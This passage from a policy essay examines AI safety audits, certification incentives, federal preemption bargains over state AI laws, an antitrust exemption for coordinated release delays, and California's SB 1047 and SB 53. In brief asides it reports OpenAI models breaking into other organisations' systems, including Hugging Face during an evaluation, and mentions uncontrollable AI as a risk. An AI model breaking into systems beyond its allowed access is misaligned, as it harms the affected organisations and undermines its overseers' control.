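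The argument about expertise has also weakened since 2020. Britain's AI Security Institute now runs some of the most demanding cyber tests of new models, and Commission officials found the flaw in ISO/IEC 42001. Both still depended on outsiders, since the institute needs companies to give it access and the Commission did not draft a replacement standard. A government seems to need less expertise to reject a bad test than to write every good one, but it still needs some.

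### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, adapted this idea. The state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. As introduced, the bill would have given developers with a certificate a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage that their models caused. The bill did not pass that year.

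Unlike Clark and Hadfield's proposal, the bill would have made joining voluntary, with the safe harbour as the reward. Supporters could reasonably argue that a developer has little reason to invite an inspection if it gains nothing from passing, and that courts judge technical care slowly and inconsistently. But liability also gives a developer a reason to look for dangers that the inspector missed. If a certified model gave an attacker working instructions for disabling a hospital's computers, a patient harmed as a result might be unable to recover anything from the developer, even if its engineers had known of the flaw.

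A safe harbour also makes a lenient certificate more valuable, because it protects the developer from claims it would otherwise have to pay when its model does harm. Developers would then want the certificate that was easiest to get. Legislators could reduce this danger by withholding the safe harbour from developers who hid information from the certifier, or by treating certification as evidence of reasonable care that an injured person could rebut.

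### What happened with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies show what can go wrong when a company pays for its own assessment. The agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors paid for the ratings until around 1970, when the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Financial regulators also wrote the ratings into their rules, letting banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds and barring some funds from buying any others. A top rating therefore worked much like a presumption of conformity.

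In the years before 2008, banks bundled home loans into complicated securities and asked credit rating agencies to rate them. A bank unhappy with one agency could go to another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Of the mortgage securities that received that rating in 2006, 83 per cent later lost it.

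The agencies might have made honest mistakes, since many people with nothing to sell also failed to foresee the fall in house prices. Better evidence that payment matters comes from the 1970s. Moody's began charging issuers for corporate bond ratings several years before Standard & Poor's, which started in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared bonds that both agencies had rated. Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's while it was the only one charging issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose to match.

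Honest auditors can produce a similar result if companies can choose which auditor's report to publish. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one auditor's tests by mistake, and that the auditors' mistakes are independent. A developer that privately consults four auditors and publishes only a favourable report has a 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59 per cent chance of getting one. The public is therefore more likely to see an unsafe model certified than if the developer had consulted only one auditor.

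### The 2026 proposal for frontier audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) try to design a system that avoids this. The paper's more than 40 contributors include Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who had disagreed about how much evidence policymakers should demand. Several others work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, and these organisations could gain business if audits became common.

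The proposal covers the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. To judge these, auditors would need confidential access to the inside of models, training records, governance documents and staff. They would choose their own measures, whereas the White House Accord only calls for auditors to confirm that a company has met the measures it chose for itself.

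Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance to distinguish light checks from deep ones. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second requires more confidential information and a broader look at the company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out a third- or fourth-level audit, for technical and organisational reasons.

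The paper recommends that auditors protect their independence by disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable opinion, and waiting before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also recommends a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Auditors would state in each report the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and the report would lapse when those conditions changed, since a model can change within days of an audit. The public would see at least a summary, while the full report would go to the company's leaders and in some cases to regulators.

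The proposal is less definite about how auditors should be paid. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into "alternative payment models," but in the meantime many auditors would still depend on fees from the companies they examine.

### Evidence on reducing the conflict

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent.

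For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the main results can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of the repeat measurements.

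In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar remedy for credit ratings, a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities. The final law only required a study, and issuers still choose their agencies.

Some evidence also supports auditing the auditors. Several countries barred the American accounting board from inspecting local audit firms whose clients sold shares in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that firms open to inspection were more willing to report weaknesses in a client's financial controls or doubts about its survival. A comparison between countries is less reliable than an experiment, but this result is consistent with the one from Gujarat.

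The evidence for publishing findings is mixed. A 2003 study of Los Angeles by Jin and Leslie found that after the county made restaurants display their hygiene grades, they became cleaner and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the data in 2019 and attributed the apparent health benefit to a salmonella outbreak that had distorted the comparison. Publication can still help other experts check an auditor's work, even if customers ignore it.

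Making certifiers pay for false certificates gives them a reason to be careful, but this too has limits. The French company PIP secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality management system. French appeal judges found the certifier negligent in 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light. Its checks of PIP's procedures had not revealed what was in the implants, so it is risky to rely too much on a standard like EN 18286, which also covers quality management.

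Liability can also drive certifiers away. When the 2010 US financial reforms exposed rating agencies to more lawsuits over ratings quoted in official documents, the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. Sales of some new securities stalled because their issuers were required to quote ratings, and the regulator suspended that requirement within days. AI auditors might react the same way if a single mistake could bankrupt them, so a law would probably have to cap their liability or require insurance.

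Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for AI than for factories, because it requires a pool of competent auditors and few organisations can now examine the most advanced models in depth. Checking the auditors' work would also be harder. The technicians in Gujarat could repeat a measurement at the same chimney with standard instruments. A second team checking an AI audit would need the same version of the model, the same access and a record of how the first team ran its tests, and the developer controls at least the first two.

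## Safety provisions traded for relief from state law and antitrust law

In June 2026, two members of the House proposed draft legislation that would have required independent audits and funded an agency to supervise the auditors. It would also have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models. In proposals like this, a company or legislator offers a federal safety measure and asks for other laws to be removed in return.

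These bargains are better documented than most of the mechanisms Yew and Judge describe, because the people who propose them write down what they offer and what they want in return. They are also harder to condemn as a group, since a federal audit requirement might protect people better than the state laws it replaces.

### Minimum and ceiling

A federal minimum lets states keep stricter laws, as many do by setting a minimum wage above the federal one. A federal ceiling overrides stricter state laws. For example, a state can't require a nutrition label on packaged food that differs from the federal label.

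Suppose one state makes AI companies report serious incidents within 5 days and the other 49 have no such law. Congress then sets a limit of 15 days. If states may keep stricter limits, companies still have 5 days in the first state and 15 everywhere else. If states may not, companies have 15 days everywhere, which is a gain for 49 states and a loss for one. The loss may extend beyond that state, because a company usually sells the same model across the country, and an early report to one state can lead the company to fix a fault for everyone.

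A ceiling also limits future state laws. If a new danger appears the year after Congress acts, states can respond at once under a federal minimum but have to wait for Congress under a ceiling.

### OpenAI's offers in 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its ideas for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, proposed that AI companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would set up secure places for testing, coordinate technical standards and share classified information about threats. Companies would keep officials informed about risks and new capabilities. The government would get this access "in exchange for providing the private sector relief from" the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year.

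Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) says that federal preemption could eliminate such bills "instantly". But most bills never become law, so the count of 781 is a poor measure of the burden companies faced. OpenAI's detailed request was also narrower. Participating companies would get protection from state rules "that focus on frontier model security", and OpenAI's example was California's vetoed SB 1047.

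That narrower request is worse for safety than the broad one might suggest, because it would replace the state laws aimed at the most severe risks with a voluntary arrangement. A company would have some reason to stay in, since it would presumably lose the protection if it left. But the submission does not specify what a company would have to do if a federal test went badly.

Lehane justified removing state law by citing competition with China. He argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, so a burdensome law would help China catch up. OpenAI offered safety provisions in exchange for relief from state law, which it wanted for the sake of competitiveness. Because OpenAI said openly what it wanted and why, the offer is a poor example of safety being used as a pretext.

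In August 2025 California was considering SB 53, a bill requiring large developers to be open about their safety practices. In a letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI's Lehane asked the state to consider developers "compliant with its state requirements when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework", such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, or when they enter a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code and already had a testing agreement with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute.

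The letter contains a sensible idea. If a company has already written a safety report for the EU, requiring another in a different format adds cost without protecting anyone. Lehane also pointed out that federal agencies, unlike states, can run tests that need classified information.

The weakness of OpenAI's proposal was that a company only had to sign the EU code. If it then broke the code, it would still have complied with California's law. California's attorney general could not have acted, and Californians would have depended on officials in Brussels to enforce the code. The federal alternative was even weaker, because CAISI's agreements were voluntary and concerned national security tests. A company could have met a state duty to publish its safety practices by letting CAISI test its models in private.

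In a post accompanying the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of "a patchwork of state rules" that could slow innovation without making anyone safer. The blogger nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called the proposal "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning that a company would choose the regulator that suited it best. The letter supports that description of the proposal's effect, but it doesn't show that OpenAI expected the EU to be lenient. Many American companies were complaining at the time that the EU was too strict. California passed SB 53 the following month without treating signing the EU code as compliance.

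After its models broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI began asking California for more rules, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI still wanted a single national rule, but *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* (Willing, 2026) reports that it now suggested amending SB 53 and backed "compatible" state laws that could become the basis of a national framework.

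### A moratorium with nothing in return

Republicans in Congress first tried to override state law without offering any federal safety rules. In May 2025 they put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into a budget bill. Supporters mostly argued that state laws would slow innovation and help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban, after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, withdrew her support. *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes her as saying that "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until Congress had passed laws on children's safety and privacy online.

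Blackburn objected to the terms of the override. She was willing to override state law if people got federal protection in its place, so anyone who wanted an override now had a reason to offer that protection.

Republican leaders considered adding an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill that autumn, but the override did not pass. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Its stated aim was American "dominance" in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and it imposed no new safety duties on companies. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and OpenAI had acknowledged in a March footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

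In 2026 the White House set out what such an act should contain. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the administration argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. This reasoning fits the development of AI better than its use. A developer can't easily train one model for Illinois and another for Texas, but a hospital in Illinois can follow Illinois rules for using a model.

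### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft that would override state law and set substantial federal rules. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Trahan said she agreed because of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Here two legislators with different aims, rather than a company, supplied the two sides of the bargain.

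The draft covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, they would have to publish and follow a safety framework. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaches.

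The audit rules are more ambitious. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" twice a year. The auditors would check whether a developer was following its own framework and, unlike auditors under the White House Accord, whether the framework reduced the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level. CAISI would write rules on conflicts of interest, and would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out not to meet the required level of safety.

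The draft leaves some familiar problems unsolved:

- Developers would still choose their auditor from among those with a licence.
- Auditors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could show wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard.
- The audit reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests.
- The listed fines apply to a developer that fails to hire an auditor, denies it access, neglects its reports and records or misleads the government. They don't clearly apply to one that reads the auditor's recommendations and ignores them, as Bullock points out.

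In return, for three years no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States would keep their general laws and their rules on how people use AI once it is released, and injured people could still sue under ordinary state law. State attorneys general could ask to receive the federal reports and enforce the federal rules.

Courts have never interpreted the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure which state laws the draft would override. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the override to cover the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The office also expected it to cover a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarking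 AI-generated content.

Federal rules, in places almost identical in wording, would replace the frontier safety laws. The draft has no real replacement for the law on training data. Its closest provision is a pilot project to design a template for documenting models and their data. An illustrator who wanted to know what a company had trained on would lose the legal right to a summary, and an audit of catastrophic risks would not help them.

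The override of state law would also start before the audits. It would begin when the Act took effect, but CAISI would first have to write rules and license at least one auditor, and developers would have up to a year to hire their first. Both would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Without renewal, states would give up their powers for three years in return for at most a little over two years of audits.

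### Safety groups against a safety bill

Several advocates of AI safety opposed this draft, which is evidence against the view that they merely provide cover for the industry. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it takes the states' floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling". His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to accept an override. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

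Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project goes further, saying in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft trades away laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return". Both parts of this claim are too strong, because compulsory audits are a substantial return and the draft expressly keeps state laws on how companies offer and use AI products. But the line between development and use creates a risk. A state might require a developer to test a chatbot for harm to children before release. The draft counts testing before release as development, so a company could argue that the state law was void.

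Bullock, who works at LawAI, calls the draft the best federal framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it overrides state law so broadly. Bullock would accept federal audits, transparency rules and incident reports that replaced only state laws on the same subjects. If the sponsors believe their draft already does this, they could remove most of the objection by saying so in the text.

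### The Senate's draft and the House plans of November

By September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill with stronger federal powers, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

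The power to block a release would go beyond the June draft, under which an auditor could warn that a model was dangerous but nobody had a clear power to stop its release. The merit of the Senate's bargain depends on details the senators had not settled, including how far the blocking power would reach and who would run the tests. They had published no text, so outsiders could not tell whether the override covered only the development of advanced models or AI in general.

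House plans in November took the other approach and would keep stronger state laws, so they amount to a federal minimum.

| Proposal | Oversight added | Oversight removed | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's submission, March 2025 | Voluntary federal testing and information sharing | State rules on frontier model security, for companies taking part | Competition with China |
| OpenAI's letter, August 2025 | None beyond agreements companies had already made | California's power to enforce its own rules against those companies | Avoiding duplication; competitiveness |
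| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Most state laws specific to AI, for ten years | Innovation and competitiveness |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None | None directly; federal lawsuits against state laws | American dominance in AI |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Published frameworks, incident reports, licensed audits, fines | State laws on model development, for three years | Safety and competitiveness |
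| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | State AI laws, to an unpublished extent | Catastrophic risk |

Safety became more prominent in these proposals over time, and the federal duties became stronger. This is probably because supporters of overriding state law had to offer more in return after the moratorium failed, and more again after the hacking incidents of 2026. If companies were getting better at using safety language to escape regulation, one would expect the duties to have become weaker.

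### One national rule or fifty

The better argument for a single rule concerns what a state government is able to do, rather than the burden of complying with a patchwork of state laws. The three state laws on frontier safety are very similar, according to Bullock, and they apply to companies that can easily afford lawyers, so complying with all three should not cost much more than complying with one.

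Illinois requires companies to pay for audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for those audits. California requires developers to publish a safety framework but can't make them say much in it. Bullock describes xAI's framework as "barebones". A federal agency could set minimum standards for audits and frameworks, and hire people to judge whether a company had met them.

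Without that capacity, the government relied on export control law in June 2026 to restrict access to two Anthropic models, though Congress had not written the law for this purpose. Anthropic had no established procedure for contesting the decision before it took effect. A statute like the Senate's would at least give officials a suitable power and give companies a way to challenge decisions in court. There is also a democratic argument for a national rule, since Texans can't vote for the California legislators whose law may determine how a model works in Texas.

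The argument for state action begins with the laws three states had passed on frontier AI when Congress had passed nothing comparable. The House draft copied much of its transparency section from California's law. Without the state laws, Obernolte and Trahan would have had less to copy, and the companies would have had less reason to want a federal bill. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, states have an opening, and even a moral duty, to protect their citizens.

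State law also protects people if a federal agency does its job badly. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. If he licensed no strict auditors, the states could do nothing about it until the override expired.

### When the exchange loses oversight

Suppose, hypothetically, that state laws now give people 10 units of protection. A federal law would give 30 if the agency enforced it vigorously and none if it didn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If the federal law is a ceiling, the expected protection is 0.5 × 30 = 15. If it is a minimum, people keep their 10 units if the agency doesn't enforce it, so the expected protection is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20.

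Either law is better than the state laws alone, and the minimum is better than the ceiling. But the minimum may be less likely to pass, because it gives legislators like Obernolte less of what they want. Suppose the minimum has a 20 per cent chance of passing and the ceiling has a 60 per cent chance. The expected value of trying for the minimum is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12, and the expected value of trying for the ceiling is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13. A legislator who cares only about safety could reasonably accept the ceiling.

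The exchange may not be worth making if the override is too broad. If the override also removes laws on training data and other subjects worth 3 units, the ceiling is worth 12 if it passes. Trying for it then has an expected value of 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 10 = 11.2, which is worse than trying for the minimum. Because breadth matters this much, Bullock objects strongly to a few words in a draft that Bullock otherwise admires.

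OpenAI's 2025 offers do badly by this measure because the federal safety provisions were voluntary or already in place. The moratorium included no federal safety provisions. The June draft is harder to judge, but it could become a clear gain if it overrode less state law and started the audits earlier.

The calculation leaves out an effect the displacement model predicts. If states couldn't pass new laws on development for three years, the threat of a law would come only from Congress, which has rarely acted. Companies might then do less in areas the federal law didn't cover.

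### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Companies and their supporters have also asked for relief from antitrust law, which protects competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing their harms and benefits to competition.

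A company may delay a model on its own, as Anthropic did when it limited access to Mythos. An agreement between two rivals to wait raises an antitrust problem. Suppose they each have a new model ready and agree to spend three more months testing. As with a cartel that limits output, customers would go without the better models during that time, and neither company would have to cut the price of its old one.

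A safety motive may not protect the agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule of the National Society of Professional Engineers that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Government encouragement may not protect the agreement either. In 1940 the Court held that oil companies had no immunity for a scheme to raise prices, even though federal officials had known about it and might have approved of it.

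Antitrust risk is hard to measure in advance, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. A cautious company lawyer may therefore tell safety researchers not to call their counterparts at a rival, even when the call would be lawful.

### What the Schiff–Banks bill would exempt

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. The bill would protect companies from antitrust law when they share information and assistance about certain security risks, or when they agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI to reduce those risks.

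The risks include help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious disruption of infrastructure, AI that people can no longer control, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. They also include AI that improves itself in a way likely to cause any of these.

The bill has several safeguards. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. Companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division before agreeing to a delay, and describe the risk and the proposed restriction. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

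Some of these safeguards are weaker than they appear. Companies would have to give notice but would not have to wait for approval, and the department would have to keep the notice secret. The bill states that its protection for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but it includes no such statement about its protection for agreements to delay. A company that fixed prices would still struggle to prove that safety was its only real purpose. But if companies proved that purpose, and the delay did not increase the risks, the government could not stop the delay merely because it was very costly to customers.

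The words "testing, or evaluation" are odd in a safety bill, since they would let rivals agree to test less. There may be a good reason to include them. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and companies might sensibly agree not to run such a test until they could contain it. But the words could also cover an agreement to skip a test that kept producing embarrassing results, if the companies could persuade a court that the test was dangerous.

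The sponsors drew attention to only part of this. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage, and the headline of *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) refers to distillation and other attacks. This is a frame in Yew and Judge's sense because it gives less prominence to the agreements to slow down, the most disputed part of the bill.

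Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican who co-sponsored the House version, had already proposed a similar exemption, including one for delay, in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives). In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to attach an exemption to the defense bill, which Congress passes every year. Attaching the exemption to that bill would have given it a better chance of becoming law, with less separate debate.

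### The charge that the request is a ruse

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the Washington Monthly, calls the large AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes another way to structure safety talks. The antitrust experts assembled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were also unenthusiastic. One warns of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another argues that the major developers have shown they don't act on safety incentives, and that the answer is regulation before release.

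The suspicion is understandable because training a new model costs a great deal, and a company earns more from its current one if no rival replaces it soon. Three leading companies that agreed to slow down could save money and keep their prices up while telling the public that they were being careful. The bill would also give them only one new duty, to notify the government before agreeing to a delay, whereas the June draft would at least require audits in return for relief from state law.

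The best reply is *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in Just Security by two supporters of the bill. They work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, so they aren't neutral. They cite testimony from Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, through which leading developers share safety information. Meserole said that because of antitrust concerns, the forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

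This is more persuasive than it would be for most safety work, because stopping distillation is in the companies' own commercial interest. If they were only using antitrust law as an excuse to avoid expensive precautions, they would still cooperate where it was profitable. They haven't, which suggests their lawyers really are worried. The lawyers may still be wrong, and the article cites no case of anyone suing AI companies for sharing safety information.

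Developers also have a good reason to want antitrust protection for agreements to delay releases. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary 30-day government review of new models. Several developers might be willing to give officials 90 days if their rivals did the same, but each would lose customers by waiting alone. An agreement to wait would solve this problem, but antitrust law makes such agreements risky. Limited releases raise the same difficulty. If one company keeps a dangerous model from the public but a rival releases a similar one, a foreign developer can distil the rival's model.

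The exemption may not help honest companies as much as its supporters hope. Almost any delay benefits a company commercially, even if it only saves computing power. The company would have to convince a court, perhaps years later and on the evidence of its own emails, that this benefit played no more than an insubstantial part in its decision. A cautious lawyer might therefore still advise against the agreement.

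### Narrower ways to get the same benefit

Most of the experts on the Chamber's panel preferred official guidance to an exemption. The Justice Department can say in a "business review letter" whether it would challenge a particular plan, and the Federal Trade Commission can issue advisory opinions. Guidance that proves too generous is easy to correct, while an exemption stays in force until Congress changes it. One expert thought a standard-setting organisation could handle safety concerns under current law.

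An article in Just Security answers that letters often take months, which is too slow when researchers have found a flaw that attackers could use next week. Guidance also doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. The article cites cybersecurity, where the agencies announced in April 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about threats. Companies remained uncertain enough that Congress passed a statutory exemption in December 2015.

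That precedent supports only the information-sharing part of the Schiff–Banks bill. The 2015 law covers sharing information and helping other companies with their defences, and it did not need to let software companies agree to postpone their products. Congress could pass the information-sharing part now and leave out the part on delay. Researchers could then warn one another about a flaw without a lawyer's approval, while agreements to delay products, which are the most likely to hide a cartel, would remain subject to ordinary antitrust law.

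If Congress also wanted to permit delays, it could require the government to approve each one, limit its length and publish the reasons. Such close supervision has a precedent from the COVID-19 pandemic, when companies coordinated supplies of medical equipment under a federal agreement that gave them an antitrust defence, and officials oversaw their meetings.

A law requiring every developer to give the government 90 days with a new model before releasing it would need no antitrust exemption, since developers would not have to make agreements with rivals. Companies can lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law does not generally punish competitors for jointly petitioning the government. The law would also work better than a private agreement because it would apply to every company. If only three companies agreed to wait, a fourth could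 release its model in the meantime and take their customers.

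## When voluntary frameworks became law

Safety frameworks are the main counterexample to the claim that voluntary promises displace regulation. Companies began writing them in 2023, and by 2026 California, New York and Illinois required them by law, while the European Union had written them into an official code. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus forming around published frameworks. The remaining dispute is whether company practice helped to produce these laws or kept them weak.

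### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. The developer would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

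The protocol resembled the frameworks that companies already had, but a court could have judged its quality, partly by considering whether it was worse than the protocols of developers with comparable models. The voluntary practices of careful companies could therefore have been used as evidence against a careless developer.

The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Google and Meta also sent objections, and Meta was especially worried about open models.

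OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that Washington, not the states, should regulate the most advanced models. It listed the voluntary commitments that it and other companies had made to the White House among the federal efforts already under way. The displacement argument predicts that companies will use promises this way, but OpenAI did not persuade the legislature. Bustamante reports in a European legal newsletter that the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9.

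Anthropic took a middle position, offering in July to support the bill if legislators accepted all its amendments (Anthropic, 2024). It wanted the state to require developers to publish a protocol but not to decide its contents. In exchange, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if defects in its protocol contributed to it. In August, Wiener removed a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and made other changes. Amodei then described the bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" in the letter where he called AI safety a nascent field.

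### The veto and the bill that followed

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted rules based on evidence.

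Newsom then convened the working group whose report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Senator Scott Wiener used the report's recommendations to expand a new bill, SB 53, in July 2025, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the final text.

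| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Those whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm at issue | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
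| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | The company decides the content, publishes it and must follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable; shutdown capability | No equivalent |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, though the company must describe how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
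| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent, for breaches that cause harm or imminently threaten public safety | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum penalty for a first serious breach would have been $100 million under SB 1047. Under SB 53 it is $1 million per violation, although one failure could involve several violations.

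SB 53 kept the fault that Newsom had emphasised in his veto. It uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so it focuses even more on the largest developers. But its duties are much lighter. This suggests that the weight of the duties mattered more to the outcome than the veto message implied, although the working group had also supplied some of the evidence Newsom wanted.

### What legislators removed, and for whom

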